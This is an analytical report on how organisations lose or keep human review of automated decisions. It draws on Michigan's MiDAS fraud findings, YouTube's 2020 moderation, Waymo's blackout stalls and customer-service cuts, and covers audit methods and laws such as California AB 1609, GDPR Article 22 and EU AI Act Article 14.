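Anthropic kept measuring its automated approver while users were handing their approvals over to it. Few organisations keep measuring when they lose their human fallback, so most of the evidence about these cases comes from courts, auditors and public hearings after something has gone wrong.

Michigan's unemployment agency left unusually full records. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it used a computer system to issue fraud accusations, rule on them and begin collecting the money, often without an official reading the file. The agency later reviewed more than 60,000 of these findings. Investigators had handled some of the cases and the rest were fully automated, which allows a rough comparison between the two groups.

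### Michigan's fraud findings

The system, MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), cost $47 million. In the *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency had written. When an employer's wage report did not fit a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply if they dealt with the agency online and 14 if they used paper. If a claimant did not reply, the system recorded that she had knowingly misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant also indicated that she had not meant to give false information.

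Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no way to judge. The agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended that the computer propose a decision and an examiner review it, though an examiner who disagreed would need a manager's approval. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive. That hesitation may have been one of the staff's most useful contributions. The penalty could reach four times the overpayment, and one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, received a bill for $34,475 on an alleged overpayment of $7,095.

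*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports the agency's review results, which cover fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 |

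News reports often give a higher error rate of 93 per cent, as Associated Press (2017) did. That figure comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the agency had checked only about half of the computer's findings.

The gap of 41 points is not a reliable measure of the difference investigators made. If they did account for the whole gap, sending them the other 40,195 cases would have prevented about 16,500 false findings. But the agency did not choose at random which cases to refer, and the referred cases may have been stronger or weaker from the start. The review also covered only findings of fraud. When an investigator cleared a claimant, there was no finding to reverse, so the 44 per cent leaves out those cases, which may have been the investigators' best work.

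Human involvement could also mean very little, because staff who decided fraud cases applied the same logic trees as the computer. In the case of another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, the agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings. But the log had the word "batch", which marks an automatic step, beside each decision, and the steps followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. If the agency's own witness could mistake a night-time batch job for an examiner's work, some cases may well be in the wrong column of the table.

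The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps to explain why so many fraud findings failed even with staff involved. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 findings that involved staff and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 per cent. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the cause was the agency's practice of averaging a person's wages for a quarter over all 13 weeks.

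Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407.13 in early 2014 before losing his job, and nothing for the rest of the quarter. Averaged over the quarter, that is about $724 a week, so he appeared to be working while he claimed benefits. A lawsuit on behalf of Grifka and others argued that any person who looked at his file could easily have seen the error, Bridge Magazine reported. The interim figures make that doubtful. Staff are a weak safeguard against a bad rule if their job is to apply it, and in roughly 4,900 cases with some staff involvement, the averaged wages still led to a finding of fraud. Excluding those cases from the reversals lowers the rate from 47.5 to about 13 per cent.

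People did help when they could find something out. In 15 per cent of the reversals, about 1,000 cases, the agency contacted the claimant and learned something it had not known. This was the same kind of contact as the caseworker's telephone call about the holiday pay, but it came two or more years late.

A reversal did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency said that in most cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Employers often did not supply one, so some of those claimants may have worked in the weeks they claimed for. The 85 per cent is best read as the share of fraud findings that the agency could not defend, which is still a terrible result for a system meant to find fraud.

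### What else changed in Michigan

MiDAS changed more than who made the agency's decisions. It also replaced a 30-year-old mainframe, and some records were lost in the move. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes documents obtained by the Detroit Free Press, which suggest that the system often judged people without all the information the agency had held. It could not read some documents that claimants had faxed in, and it reopened cases going back to 2007, for which the supporting papers were often missing. A human examiner would have lacked the same papers but might have noticed the gap.

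The agency had also shrunk. Associated Press' *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (2012) reports the state's announcement, a year before MiDAS started, that it would lay off as many as 400 of its 1,200 unemployment insurance workers. Bridge Magazine presents the computer as their replacement. The state attributed the layoffs to a drop in federal funding and caseloads that had halved since 2009, and 179 of the workers were temporary staff. Either way, the agency had far fewer people to answer the telephone when the fraud notices went out.

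Michigan recorded 23,385 fraud cases in 2014, more than three times the 7,164 recorded in 2013. But 2013 was a low year, and the 2014 total was slightly more than double the 10,535 cases in 2012. The number of cases had also nearly quadrupled between 2009 and 2012, before MiDAS existed.

### How notice and appeal failed

A claimant whom the system wrongly accused could ask the agency to reconsider and then appeal to a judge, but she had to know about the accusation, understand it and act within 30 days.

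MiDAS posted many questionnaires and notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking after finding work, and sent others to old addresses. The agency had also dropped the questionnaire's earlier warning that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud. Claimants then received two different notices with the same title and form number. Neither explained why the agency thought they had acted deliberately, or that it could accept a late appeal for good cause. Once the 30 days to appeal had passed, MiDAS demanded payment, and if claimants did not pay, it took the money from their tax refunds and wages.

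MiDAS treated a claimant's silence as proof of fraud and further silence as acceptance of that finding, the opposite of failing closed.

Some of the accused did reach a human being, but not one who could decide their case. Jason Doss, a car worker, discovered in March 2015 that the state was taking part of his pay. He told Bridge Magazine that he called five or ten times before getting through, then waited 45 minutes and was transferred three times, only to be told that he owed $84,000. Grifka took his pay stubs to an agency office three times. Staff told him to fill in paperwork that somebody might look at.

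Appeals caught few of the errors. They settled 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, while another 62,784 were not appealed. When the agency eventually reviewed the unappealed cases, it reversed about 70 per cent of them, which suggests that a low appeal rate is weak evidence of accuracy.

Claimants who did appeal usually fared well. Judges fully upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that came before them, according to a state audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). But the backlog of all unemployment appeals, which had started to grow before MiDAS began, peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

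The judges' decisions could have warned the agency that its system was failing. In April 2014 one judge dismissed a fraud finding against a landscaping worker, Robert Kester, and blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". The agency's representative conceded that Kester had committed no fraud. In July another judge wrote that MiDAS had been unable to read the evidence in a case. Despite these rulings, the agency let the system go on deciding fraud cases alone for more than a year, until August 2015. A law professor, Steve Gray, said that agency staff had told him of the problem in 2014 and were making no progress on it internally.

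A federal appeals court later ruled, in 2023, that two agency supervisors were immune from claims by Cahoo, Mendyk and two others, because it was not clearly established in law that the questionnaires and notices were inadequate (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). All four claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before the state took any money. The court did not decide whether the forms were constitutional or rule on the computer's role in deciding cases. Cahoo had admitted deleting the agency's emails, and Mendyk had admitted that she was responsible for keeping her address up to date. But such lapses are ordinary, and an appeal process that works only for people who never make them will miss many errors.

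Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer. The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million, and a separate $20 million settlement received final approval in January 2024. In the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), the claimants' lawyer blamed "the use of algorithms instead of people", while the agency's director cited the limitations of its computer system. Neither explanation included the averaging rule, which caused harm whether or not staff were involved.

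### YouTube in the spring of 2020

In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic. Normally, its software flags videos that may break its rules, and reviewers make the decision. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) reports that reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter.

YouTube then let the software remove more flagged videos without human review, knowing that some innocent videos would go too. Limiting removals to what the remaining reviewers could handle would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted a lower level of accuracy.

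| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 or 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | about 0.7% | about 1.4% |

The appeal counts are from MyJoyOnline. The number of first-quarter removals is uncertain. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million, while Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives 6.1 million. Only the lower figure fits YouTube's own statement that removals more than doubled. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000.

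The number of wrong removals is much harder to establish than the number of reinstatements. It was at least about 161,000, assuming the reviewers who handled the appeals were right. If removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that were appealed, it would be about 5.7 million. The true number must be well below that, because creators with a good case are more likely to appeal. But fewer than 3 per cent of removals led to an appeal, and the experience of Michigan's claimants suggests that we should not assume the rest were uncontested because creators had no complaint. The quarterly figures also do not match exactly, because a reinstated video may have been removed in an earlier quarter, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

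The doubled reinstatement rate also combines the effects of having fewer reviewers and of YouTube telling its software to remove more videos. If YouTube had chosen to risk removing too little instead, the same shortage of reviewers might have led to few extra wrong removals but left many more harmful videos online. Another company that lost as many reviewers could therefore have got quite different figures.

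Facebook also had fewer reviewers in spring 2020, and it relied heavily on people to judge posts about suicide, self-injury and child exploitation. It reported in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020) that it had acted on fewer of these posts as a result. On Instagram, which it owns, it acted on 277,400 pieces of suicide and self-injury content from April to June and 1.3 million in the following quarter, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020). Some of that rise may reflect better software or a change in what people posted. Still, YouTube took down videos that nobody had reviewed, while many unreviewed posts on Facebook apparently stayed up, which suggests that the direction of the error depends on what happens to a case when no reviewer is available.

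YouTube decided not to issue strikes, which count against a creator's account, for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. It also assigned extra staff to appeals. In terms of the threshold formula, the company reduced the harm from each wrong decision just as it began making more of them. Michigan, by contrast, attached a penalty of up to four times the debt to decisions that no one had checked.

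Adding appeals staff moved human review from before a video's removal to after it. This works tolerably for a cooking video, which loses some of its audience while it is offline. It works less well for a video about an event the next day, and it does not help creators who never appeal.

By September 2020 YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, acknowledged that machines could not be as precise as people (Tubefilter, 2020). From July to September 2022, the company removed 5.6 million videos, received roughly 271,000 appeals and reinstated about 29,000 videos (Google, 2022). Reinstatements equalled 11 per cent of appeals, compared with 50 per cent in the spring of 2020. The return of the reviewers probably helped lower this share, but the software had also had two more years of development, and YouTube was no longer choosing to remove too much.

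YouTube and Facebook also say they need human review to train their systems. A company that permanently stopped using reviewers would gradually lose the means of improving the software that replaced them.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

During the blackout of 20 December 2025, caused by a fire at an electrical substation, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but far more of them than usual requested confirmation from a person that it was safe to go. Waymo says it introduced these confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and that they had worked during smaller outages. The company had not cut its remote staff before the blackout.

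This time the requests came faster than people could answer them. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority puts the number of stalled cars at more than 1,500. That may count some cars more than once, because Fortune reported that Waymo operated only hundreds in the city. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and police or other emergency crews moved at least two themselves. Waymo's cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, as well as the ambulance that lost 40 minutes. One of the fires was the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City officials said at the March 2026 hearing that Waymo had taken almost an hour to respond in one case.

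The dark signals were a major cause of the congestion, so Waymo was not responsible for every delay that evening. The company paused its service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. Koopman, the expert on driverless cars, thought Waymo should have stopped as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

Waymo's account does not explain how the backlog grew so large. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith suggests that companies in this industry have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than the staff can handle. Delays can then keep growing beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. For example, some stalled cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so an operator who answered requests in the order they arrived might clear one car to move while the car in front of it was still waiting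 for an answer.

Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane has reached a safe state. Engineers class a car as level 4 if it can handle problems on its own, and as level 3 if it may need a human to take over. Smith says a car that waits in a live lane for remote help, when a human driver would not wait there, arguably belongs in level 3. By that standard, a car has to get off the road to fail closed, so stopping in a junction is not enough.

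### A queue of stopped cars

Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many cars it has for each remote operator, so these figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that 1,000 cars are on the road and each sends a request for help once every 100 minutes, so an average of ten requests arrive every minute. Ten operators who each take half a minute to answer a request can handle 20 a minute. If the requests are independent, more than 20 will arrive in the same minute only about once in ten hours. A manager could reasonably conclude that the team is twice as big as it needs to be.

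Then the power fails, and each moving car starts to ask once every 20 minutes. Now 50 requests arrive every minute, the team still answers 20, and the queue grows by 30 a minute. It does not grow forever, because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no new requests. The queue stops growing when the cars that are still moving ask exactly as fast as the operators can answer:

(1,000 − stopped cars) / 20 = 20.

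The calculation gives 600 stopped cars, more than half the fleet. At 20 answers a minute, a car that joins the back of the queue waits 30 minutes, up from almost nothing before requests from each moving car rose fivefold.

| Illustrative case, during the blackout | Cars stopped | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten operators, half a minute per answer | 600 | 30 minutes |
| Ten operators, a full minute per answer | 800 | 80 minutes |
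| Twenty operators, half a minute per answer | 200 | 5 minutes |
| Ten operators, cars ask half as often | 200 | 10 minutes |

The second row is probably closer to a real emergency, when questions are harder and operators are working in unfamiliar conditions. Keeping all 1,000 cars moving would take at least 25 operators at the faster speed, and 20 of those 25 would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

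Few companies will pay for that, which makes the other remedies more attractive. Waymo's main fix was to send its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This is the last row in the example, and it frees as many cars as doubling the staff. It also removes some human checks. Little is lost if operators nearly always told the car to go ahead, since most of those checks were then unnecessary, but Waymo has given no figure for how often they said no.

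The fix is also specific to power cuts. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when a message about dark signals would not help the cars deal with blocked roads and debris. His advice to suspend the service early applies more widely. In the example, ten operators can support 400 moving cars through the blackout. Taking the other 600 off the road at the start would leave the same number moving, but the 600 would be parked at the kerb or in a depot instead of stuck in junctions.

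Waymo also told the hearing that it had introduced triage to handle the most serious problems first. Triage does not change the average wait, but it shortens the wait for the most urgent cases. Moving a car in front of an ambulance to the head of the queue would save the ambulance up to half an hour and delay each of the other cars by about three seconds.

The same arithmetic applies to an office that processes paperwork. If a large employer changed how it reports holiday pay, thousands of claims like the one from the woman with the May payment could reach caseworkers in one week. Staff can also disappear all at once, as YouTube's reviewers did. Michigan cut its workforce after its caseload had halved, even though the next recession would bring claims back all at once. Average demand is a poor guide to whether a human fallback is large enough, because people are often most needed on days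 when every case needs them.

### Customer service and the cuts nobody reports

Companies that replace customer service staff seldom have to explain themselves to a judge or a city committee, so there is little public record of these cases. Klarna, a buy-now-pay-later company, is a much-cited example. According to the Tuck School of Business, it replaced most of its customer service representatives with AI in 2024 to cut costs. The AI had difficulty with complex problems and delicate conversations, so Klarna reduced its use and brought people back.

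That account describes a cut and a reversal but does not compare repeat contacts, complaints or waiting times before and after. It is therefore unclear whether the AI served nearly everybody well and failed a small group with difficult problems, or was mediocre throughout. Klarna would need a few skilled people and a reliable way to reach them in the first case, and most of its old staff back in the second. The cut also dates from 2024, so its failure is poor evidence of what late-2026 models could do in the same job.

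Stories like Klarna's attract attention because something went wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 companies cut their support staff and ten regret it. If eight of the ten failures reach the news but only two of the 90 successes do, four in five stories will be about failure, although the true rate is one in ten. A reader of the news would conclude that most such cuts backfire. The Michigan and Waymo cases carry the same bias, since hardly anyone would have studied either if it had gone smoothly. YouTube's figures are less biased in this way because Google publishes them every quarter, whether or not they are flattering.

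The opposite bias also exists, because an organisation that has just automated something has a strong incentive to announce a success and may not yet know of the errors. In 2014 Michigan's agency said it was "now more responsive and efficient with its customers", and its consultants' reports that year mostly praised the efficiency of the new system, MiDAS. Anyone collecting examples of successful automation at the time might well have included it. A cut that draws no complaints may still have harmed people who did not know they could complain.

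To count as a real success, a company would have to cut its staff, keep measuring quality the same way, and include the customers who gave up. The Taobao experiment comes closest on one measure, repeat contacts, but Alibaba had kept its supervisors. A company that dismissed its supervisors because of that result would be relying on the minority of chats that had not needed them.

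## Auditing handoffs and the laws that require a reachable person

Every handoff leaves a record, so an organisation can easily count them. In customer service the usual measure is **containment**, the share of contacts that never reach a person. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, points out that a customer who gets a useless reply and closes the chat counts as a success. One pharmacy customer complained to New York City of spending more than four minutes yelling at an AI phone system just to leave a message. With an insurance or dosage problem, the customer could only go to the shop or give up on the prescription, and either choice would have raised the phone system's containment.

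A fall in the handoff rate is good news only if the system has improved and needs less help. The rate can also fall because the system now acts with less confidence, for instance when a new model acts at 55 per cent confidence where the old one handed off at 80. Or the system may be the same as before, and more people hang up before anyone answers.

Some companies also have a financial reason to prefer fewer handoffs. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This is fair to clients, who no longer pay for the AI's failures, but it means Zendesk earns more when its AI hands fewer conversations to humans.

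### A sampling audit

To find missed handoffs, someone has to review cases the system kept. Reviewing only the cases people already see isn't enough because of the selective labels problem: human judgments exist only for the cases the system handed off, which may differ from those it kept.

Suppose a system receives 100,000 cases in a year and hands off 2,000. The people who take them judge that 1,600 needed a person and 400 did not. Reviewers then draw 1,000 of the other 98,000 cases at random and find 15 that the system should have handed off. The estimates are

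missed handoffs = 98,000 × 15/1,000 = 1,470

share caught = 1,600 / (1,600 + 1,470) = 52 per cent.

So the system catches about half of the cases it should. Another random sample of 1,000 would probably not contain exactly 15 missed handoffs. The usual 95 per cent range for the total is roughly 900 to 2,400, so the share caught could be anywhere from 40 to 64 per cent. This range is wide, but it is more informative than the 2 per cent handoff rate, which doesn't measure missed handoffs.

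Even if the reviewers had found no missed handoffs in a sample of 1,000 kept cases, the system could still have missed some. When a share m of the kept cases are missed handoffs, the chance of drawing 1,000 cases without one is (1 − m)^1,000. That chance is still 5 per cent when m is 0.3 per cent, or about 290 cases. A clean sample would therefore support the claim that the system missed no more than about 290 handoffs and caught at least 84 per cent. To lower that limit to 30, the reviewers would have to check more than 9,000 cases and find no missed handoffs.

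The reviewers need a written rule for what counts as a missed handoff. They should see what the system could have known at the time and ask whether a person should have decided. Whether the decision was wrong is a poor test. In the benefits example, none of the 40 errors on routine claims was a missed handoff, because the system had been 95 per cent confident about each claim. A system that settles a claim at 55 per cent confidence has missed a handoff even if its decision turns out to be right.

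Reviewers' mistakes matter a great deal because missed handoffs are rare. If reviewers wrongly flag 1 per cent of the cases the system was right to keep, about ten of the 15 findings are false. The true number of missed handoffs is then nearer 500, and the system hands off about three-quarters of the cases it should. A second reviewer who checks each flagged case without seeing the first verdict would remove most of these false findings with little extra work. Missed handoffs that reviewers fail to flag are harder to find. Reviewers who see the system's answer first may agree with it for that reason, so the auditor should hide it from them.

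Now suppose that handoffs fall to 1,000 the next year and containment rises from 98 to 99 per cent. Three invented explanations give the same headline figure:

| Why handoffs fell | Cases that needed a person | Of these, reached one | Did not | Expected findings in 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system improved | 1,200 | 900 | 300 | 3 |
| The system became bolder | 3,070 | 900 | 2,170 | 22 |
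| Customers gave up waiting | 3,070 | 800 | 2,270 | 23 |

The sample easily distinguishes the improved system from the other two, but in the last row it does so only if the auditor includes contacts that customers abandoned. A company might well exclude those as incomplete records. Then 1,000 checks would find about 15 missed handoffs, the same as the year before, and the audit would leave out the 800 people who needed help and stopped waiting for it.

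### Planted cases, logs and traces

Even if the sample includes abandoned contacts, an auditor cannot tell from it whether the system has become less cautious or the queue has grown longer. The sample is also inefficient, since 985 of the 1,000 checks only confirm that the system was right. The auditor can instead plant test cases that plainly need a person, such as a claim with conflicting dates, and count how many the system hands off.

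If the system hands off 52 of 100 planted problem cases, the 95 per cent range for the share caught is about 42 to 62 per cent. A hundred planted cases thus measure the catch rate about as precisely as a thousand random checks. But they cover only the problems somebody thought to plant, and the system may do worse on others. The auditor should also plant complete, ordinary cases, because otherwise a system that hands off everything would get a perfect score.

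Planted errors can also test people, as in the study that slipped dangerous commands into testers' approval prompts. An office could place a few wrong decisions in its caseworkers' queue, but it would need to withdraw them before they took effect.

Auditors can use logs to explain results that counts alone cannot. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a common format for recording work that people and AI agents share. They observe that in many systems an abstention looks the same as a timeout, so their format records a deliberate "I should not decide this" separately from silence, failure or a low-confidence answer. It also records any change a person makes to the agent's work and the reason for it.

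In one example, an agent handling a refund proposes a credit above its limit and asks for review. The reviewer lowers or raises the amount and records that it is a goodwill adjustment, and a second reviewer has to agree because the new figure crosses another limit. Weeks later, an auditor can replay every step. The format is still a draft from a company that builds such systems, and the company advises anyone who needs stability to wait for a later version.

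A log like this would let the company in the table tell its two bad explanations apart, because it would show abandoned requests as unanswered. It would also help sort the 400 needless handoffs by cause, but it would not reveal the missed handoffs.

The most direct test of an escalation path is to use it. An auditor makes a request as an ordinary claimant or customer would, then follows it until it reaches a named person who can change the outcome. The auditor records the time taken, the number of transfers and, if the request never reaches such a person, where it stalled. Michigan's unemployment agency would have passed an audit that checked only whether a human answered, because Jason Doss reached a person there who could not decide his case.

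### Surge tests and drills

In a surge test, the organisation sends its staff many times the normal number of requests, or replays its worst day at several times the volume, and measures how the wait grows. A single trace on a quiet day cannot show this. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked in smaller outages before the San Francisco backlog, so the test has to use volumes well above any on record. It should include a few urgent cases, to check whether staff reach them first, and a period in which nobody answers, to check whether the system fails closed.

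Drills test what staff can still do without the AI system. An office might switch the system off for a day, or give caseworkers old claims with the system's answers removed, and compare their speed and accuracy with the last drill. Suppose the office's emergency plan assumes that each caseworker settles 20 claims a day, but in the drill each settles 12. The plan then needs two-thirds more caseworkers than the office has. Most managers will dislike stopping a working system for a drill, but otherwise they would discover the shortage during an outage.

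Some of these methods still work after an organisation has removed its human fallback.

| Method | With no fallback left | Skilled reviewers needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of kept cases | Possible if the organisation hires reviewers for the audit | Yes |
| Planted cases | Possible for missed handoffs, if the system still has a way to ask | Yes, to write new cases; old ones can be reused for a time |
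| Logs of abstentions and reasons | Possible, but nobody judges whether the abstention was right | No, to collect them; yes, to judge them |
| Tracing a request | Possible, and the trace fails | Hardly |
| Surge test | Only the system's behaviour when nobody answers | No, to measure waits; yes, to judge answers |
| Drill without the system | Impossible | Yes |

The first two rows of the table are somewhat optimistic. Hired reviewers may not know the organisation's rules, and its former caseworkers will forget them. Planted cases also go out of date as rules change and employers find new ways to report holiday pay. An organisation that plans to cut its reviewers would do well to have them build a large set of test cases first, and to keep a few reviewers to check samples. Checking 1,000 cases a year at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, or under seven weeks of one person's time.

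### Who can demand a person

All these methods depend on an organisation that wants to know, or on somebody who can make it find out. Two American rules and two European ones take different approaches to this. In brief:

| Rule | Who may demand a person | Power that person must have | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1609 | Customers who live in California, from large businesses | To give customer service | Minutes to connection, kept appointments, length of holds |
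| New York City, proposed | Customers of companies doing business in the city | To act as a human representative | Whether one step joins the queue, accuracy of the stated wait, how often the bot goes in circles |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone facing a serious decision made solely by automated means | To change the decision, under regulators' guidance | Time to a reply, share of contested decisions changed, evidence that the reviewer read the file |
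| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Nobody directly | To override the system and stop it | Whether overrides and the stop control work, and staff know how to use them |

### California's fifteen minutes

California's governor approved the customer service law on 28 September 2026, and according to PYMNTS it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. During business hours, they must let customers ask for a human agent through a common command, such as a menu choice or a spoken request. They must make a "good faith effort" to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give a specific appointment within one business day.

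The business chooses between the two options, so a company would comply even if it never connected anyone within 15 minutes and always booked a call for the next day. After the customer gets through, the business must also try to keep each hold under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour.

The law defines an agent broadly, as a natural person who provides direct customer service or support. It does not require that person to be able to approve a refund or reverse a charge, so an agent who could only repeat the chatbot's answer would arguably satisfy it.

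An auditor can easily measure waiting times, but exceeding the limit does not settle whether a business has broken the law. A business can show good faith by having "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, so an auditor would also have to examine its staffing plan. Even if a hundred test requests all connect in time, about 3 per cent of customers could still be waiting longer.

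The law also excuses a business that cannot comply because of unforeseen circumstances or an emergency, including a grid emergency or a telecommunications outage. This exemption is reasonable because nobody can staff for every disaster, but it makes the duty weakest in the conditions where human fallbacks have failed most visibly. It also leaves companies with little legal reason to run a surge test.

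Hospitals are exempt for nearly everything connected with care, from appointments to billing. So are consumer reporting agencies, which keep people's credit records. Only a public prosecutor can enforce the law, so customers cannot sue under it. Penalties are up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the law does not define what counts as a single violation. If each customer left without an agent is a separate violation, penalties for 1,000 customers could reach almost $10 million. If the faulty system counts as one violation, the maximum is $5,000.

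### New York City's proposal

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed its rule on 20 October 2026. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, describes a requirement to connect people quickly to a human if the chatbot cannot help. The requirement is softer in Brinsa's more detailed account, where the city presumes that a company is breaking the rule if it offers no way to reach a person, but the company can try to prove otherwise.

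The standard route is a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in line for a human and gives an estimated wait. If nobody is free or the line is unreasonably long, the company can offer one of seven alternatives, including an email address, a contact form and a callback with a stated time. Brinsa's account mentions no requirement that the human the customer reaches be able to fix the problem.

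The proposal is broader than California's law in two ways. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that it would apply to any company doing business in the city, whatever its size. It would also cover any system in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating, including old telephone menus as well as chatbots. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* adds that failing to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a human would be a deceptive trade practice.

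The city's rule would also forbid companies to keep sending customers to menus that do not address their problem, or to give them irrelevant or wrong information. This part concerns missed handoffs, which California's law does not address. A chatbot that keeps repeating unhelpful answers instead of handing off a case it cannot solve could break the city's rule even if the customer never asked for a person. An auditor could test for this by planting questions the chatbot cannot answer.

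The fines are small, at $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 after that. The city scheduled a hearing for 19 November. It had set no effective date when it announced the proposal, and it promised companies a transition period after the rule takes effect.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Neither American rule would help the woman with the May payment, because a benefits office is not a business. She would have a stronger claim in the European Union. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as refusing a benefit does.

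The right has three exceptions: decisions necessary for a contract, decisions authorised by EU or national law, and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. For decisions based on contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, and Finland relies on appeals and requests for reconsideration to provide them.

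Article 22 does not define "human intervention", but the EU's data protection regulators did in their 2018 guidance. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The regulators also warned that an organisation cannot escape the rule by adding a person who routinely applies the machine's result. Michigan's telephone staff would not have met that test, and neither would a caseworker who clicks "approve" without reading.

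The Court of Justice of the EU closed another gap in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a person later signs off on the result.

Article 12 of the same regulation gives an organisation one month to tell the person what it has done about a request, and it can extend this by two months when requests are complex or numerous. California's limits are in minutes and hours because they concern reaching someone to talk to. The European limit matters more to the woman waiting for her benefit because it concerns reaching someone who can decide, although three months is a long time to go without income.

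### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 leaves it to the individual to object. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and many systems used in hiring and credit scoring.

The overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it goes wrong, and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. They must be able to disregard or reverse any output, and to use a stop button or something similar that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". Waymo's stalled cars arguably did not stop safely. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must normally confirm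 a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system has a matching duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months where it controls them. Auditors can use these logs, although an office could comply and still delete them before a slow appeal finished.

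These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until the relevant date, an auditor can use Article 14 as a benchmark but generally cannot report a failure to meet it as a legal breach.

Article 14 does not let the claimant herself demand a person. Article 86 will give her a right to an explanation of the system's part in the decision, which would help her write a better appeal. The Act may also exclude some of the systems she is most likely to encounter. Its preamble leaves out software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so Finland's fixed-rule system for employment statements probably falls outside it, and a system like Michigan's MiDAS might too. Article 22 applies regardless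 of the technology used.

### The objection from cost

The business groups that opposed California's law argued that it would be expensive and make service worse. CalChamber (2026), which led a coalition of them, wrote in April that the bill would raise costs and stress employees. In May it added that rigid time limits make agents rush, which leads to more errors, particularly in complex cases. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised the original version, which allowed only five minutes.

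Rushing is a danger because hurried agents are less accurate and may not be worth consulting. But the legislature changed the bill after these complaints. The final text has the longer limit, the appointment option and the good-faith standard. It limits how long customers wait, but not how long agents talk to them. A business with a surge of requests can spread them over the next working day. The one-hour limit on total waiting could still cause problems in cases that need several specialists.

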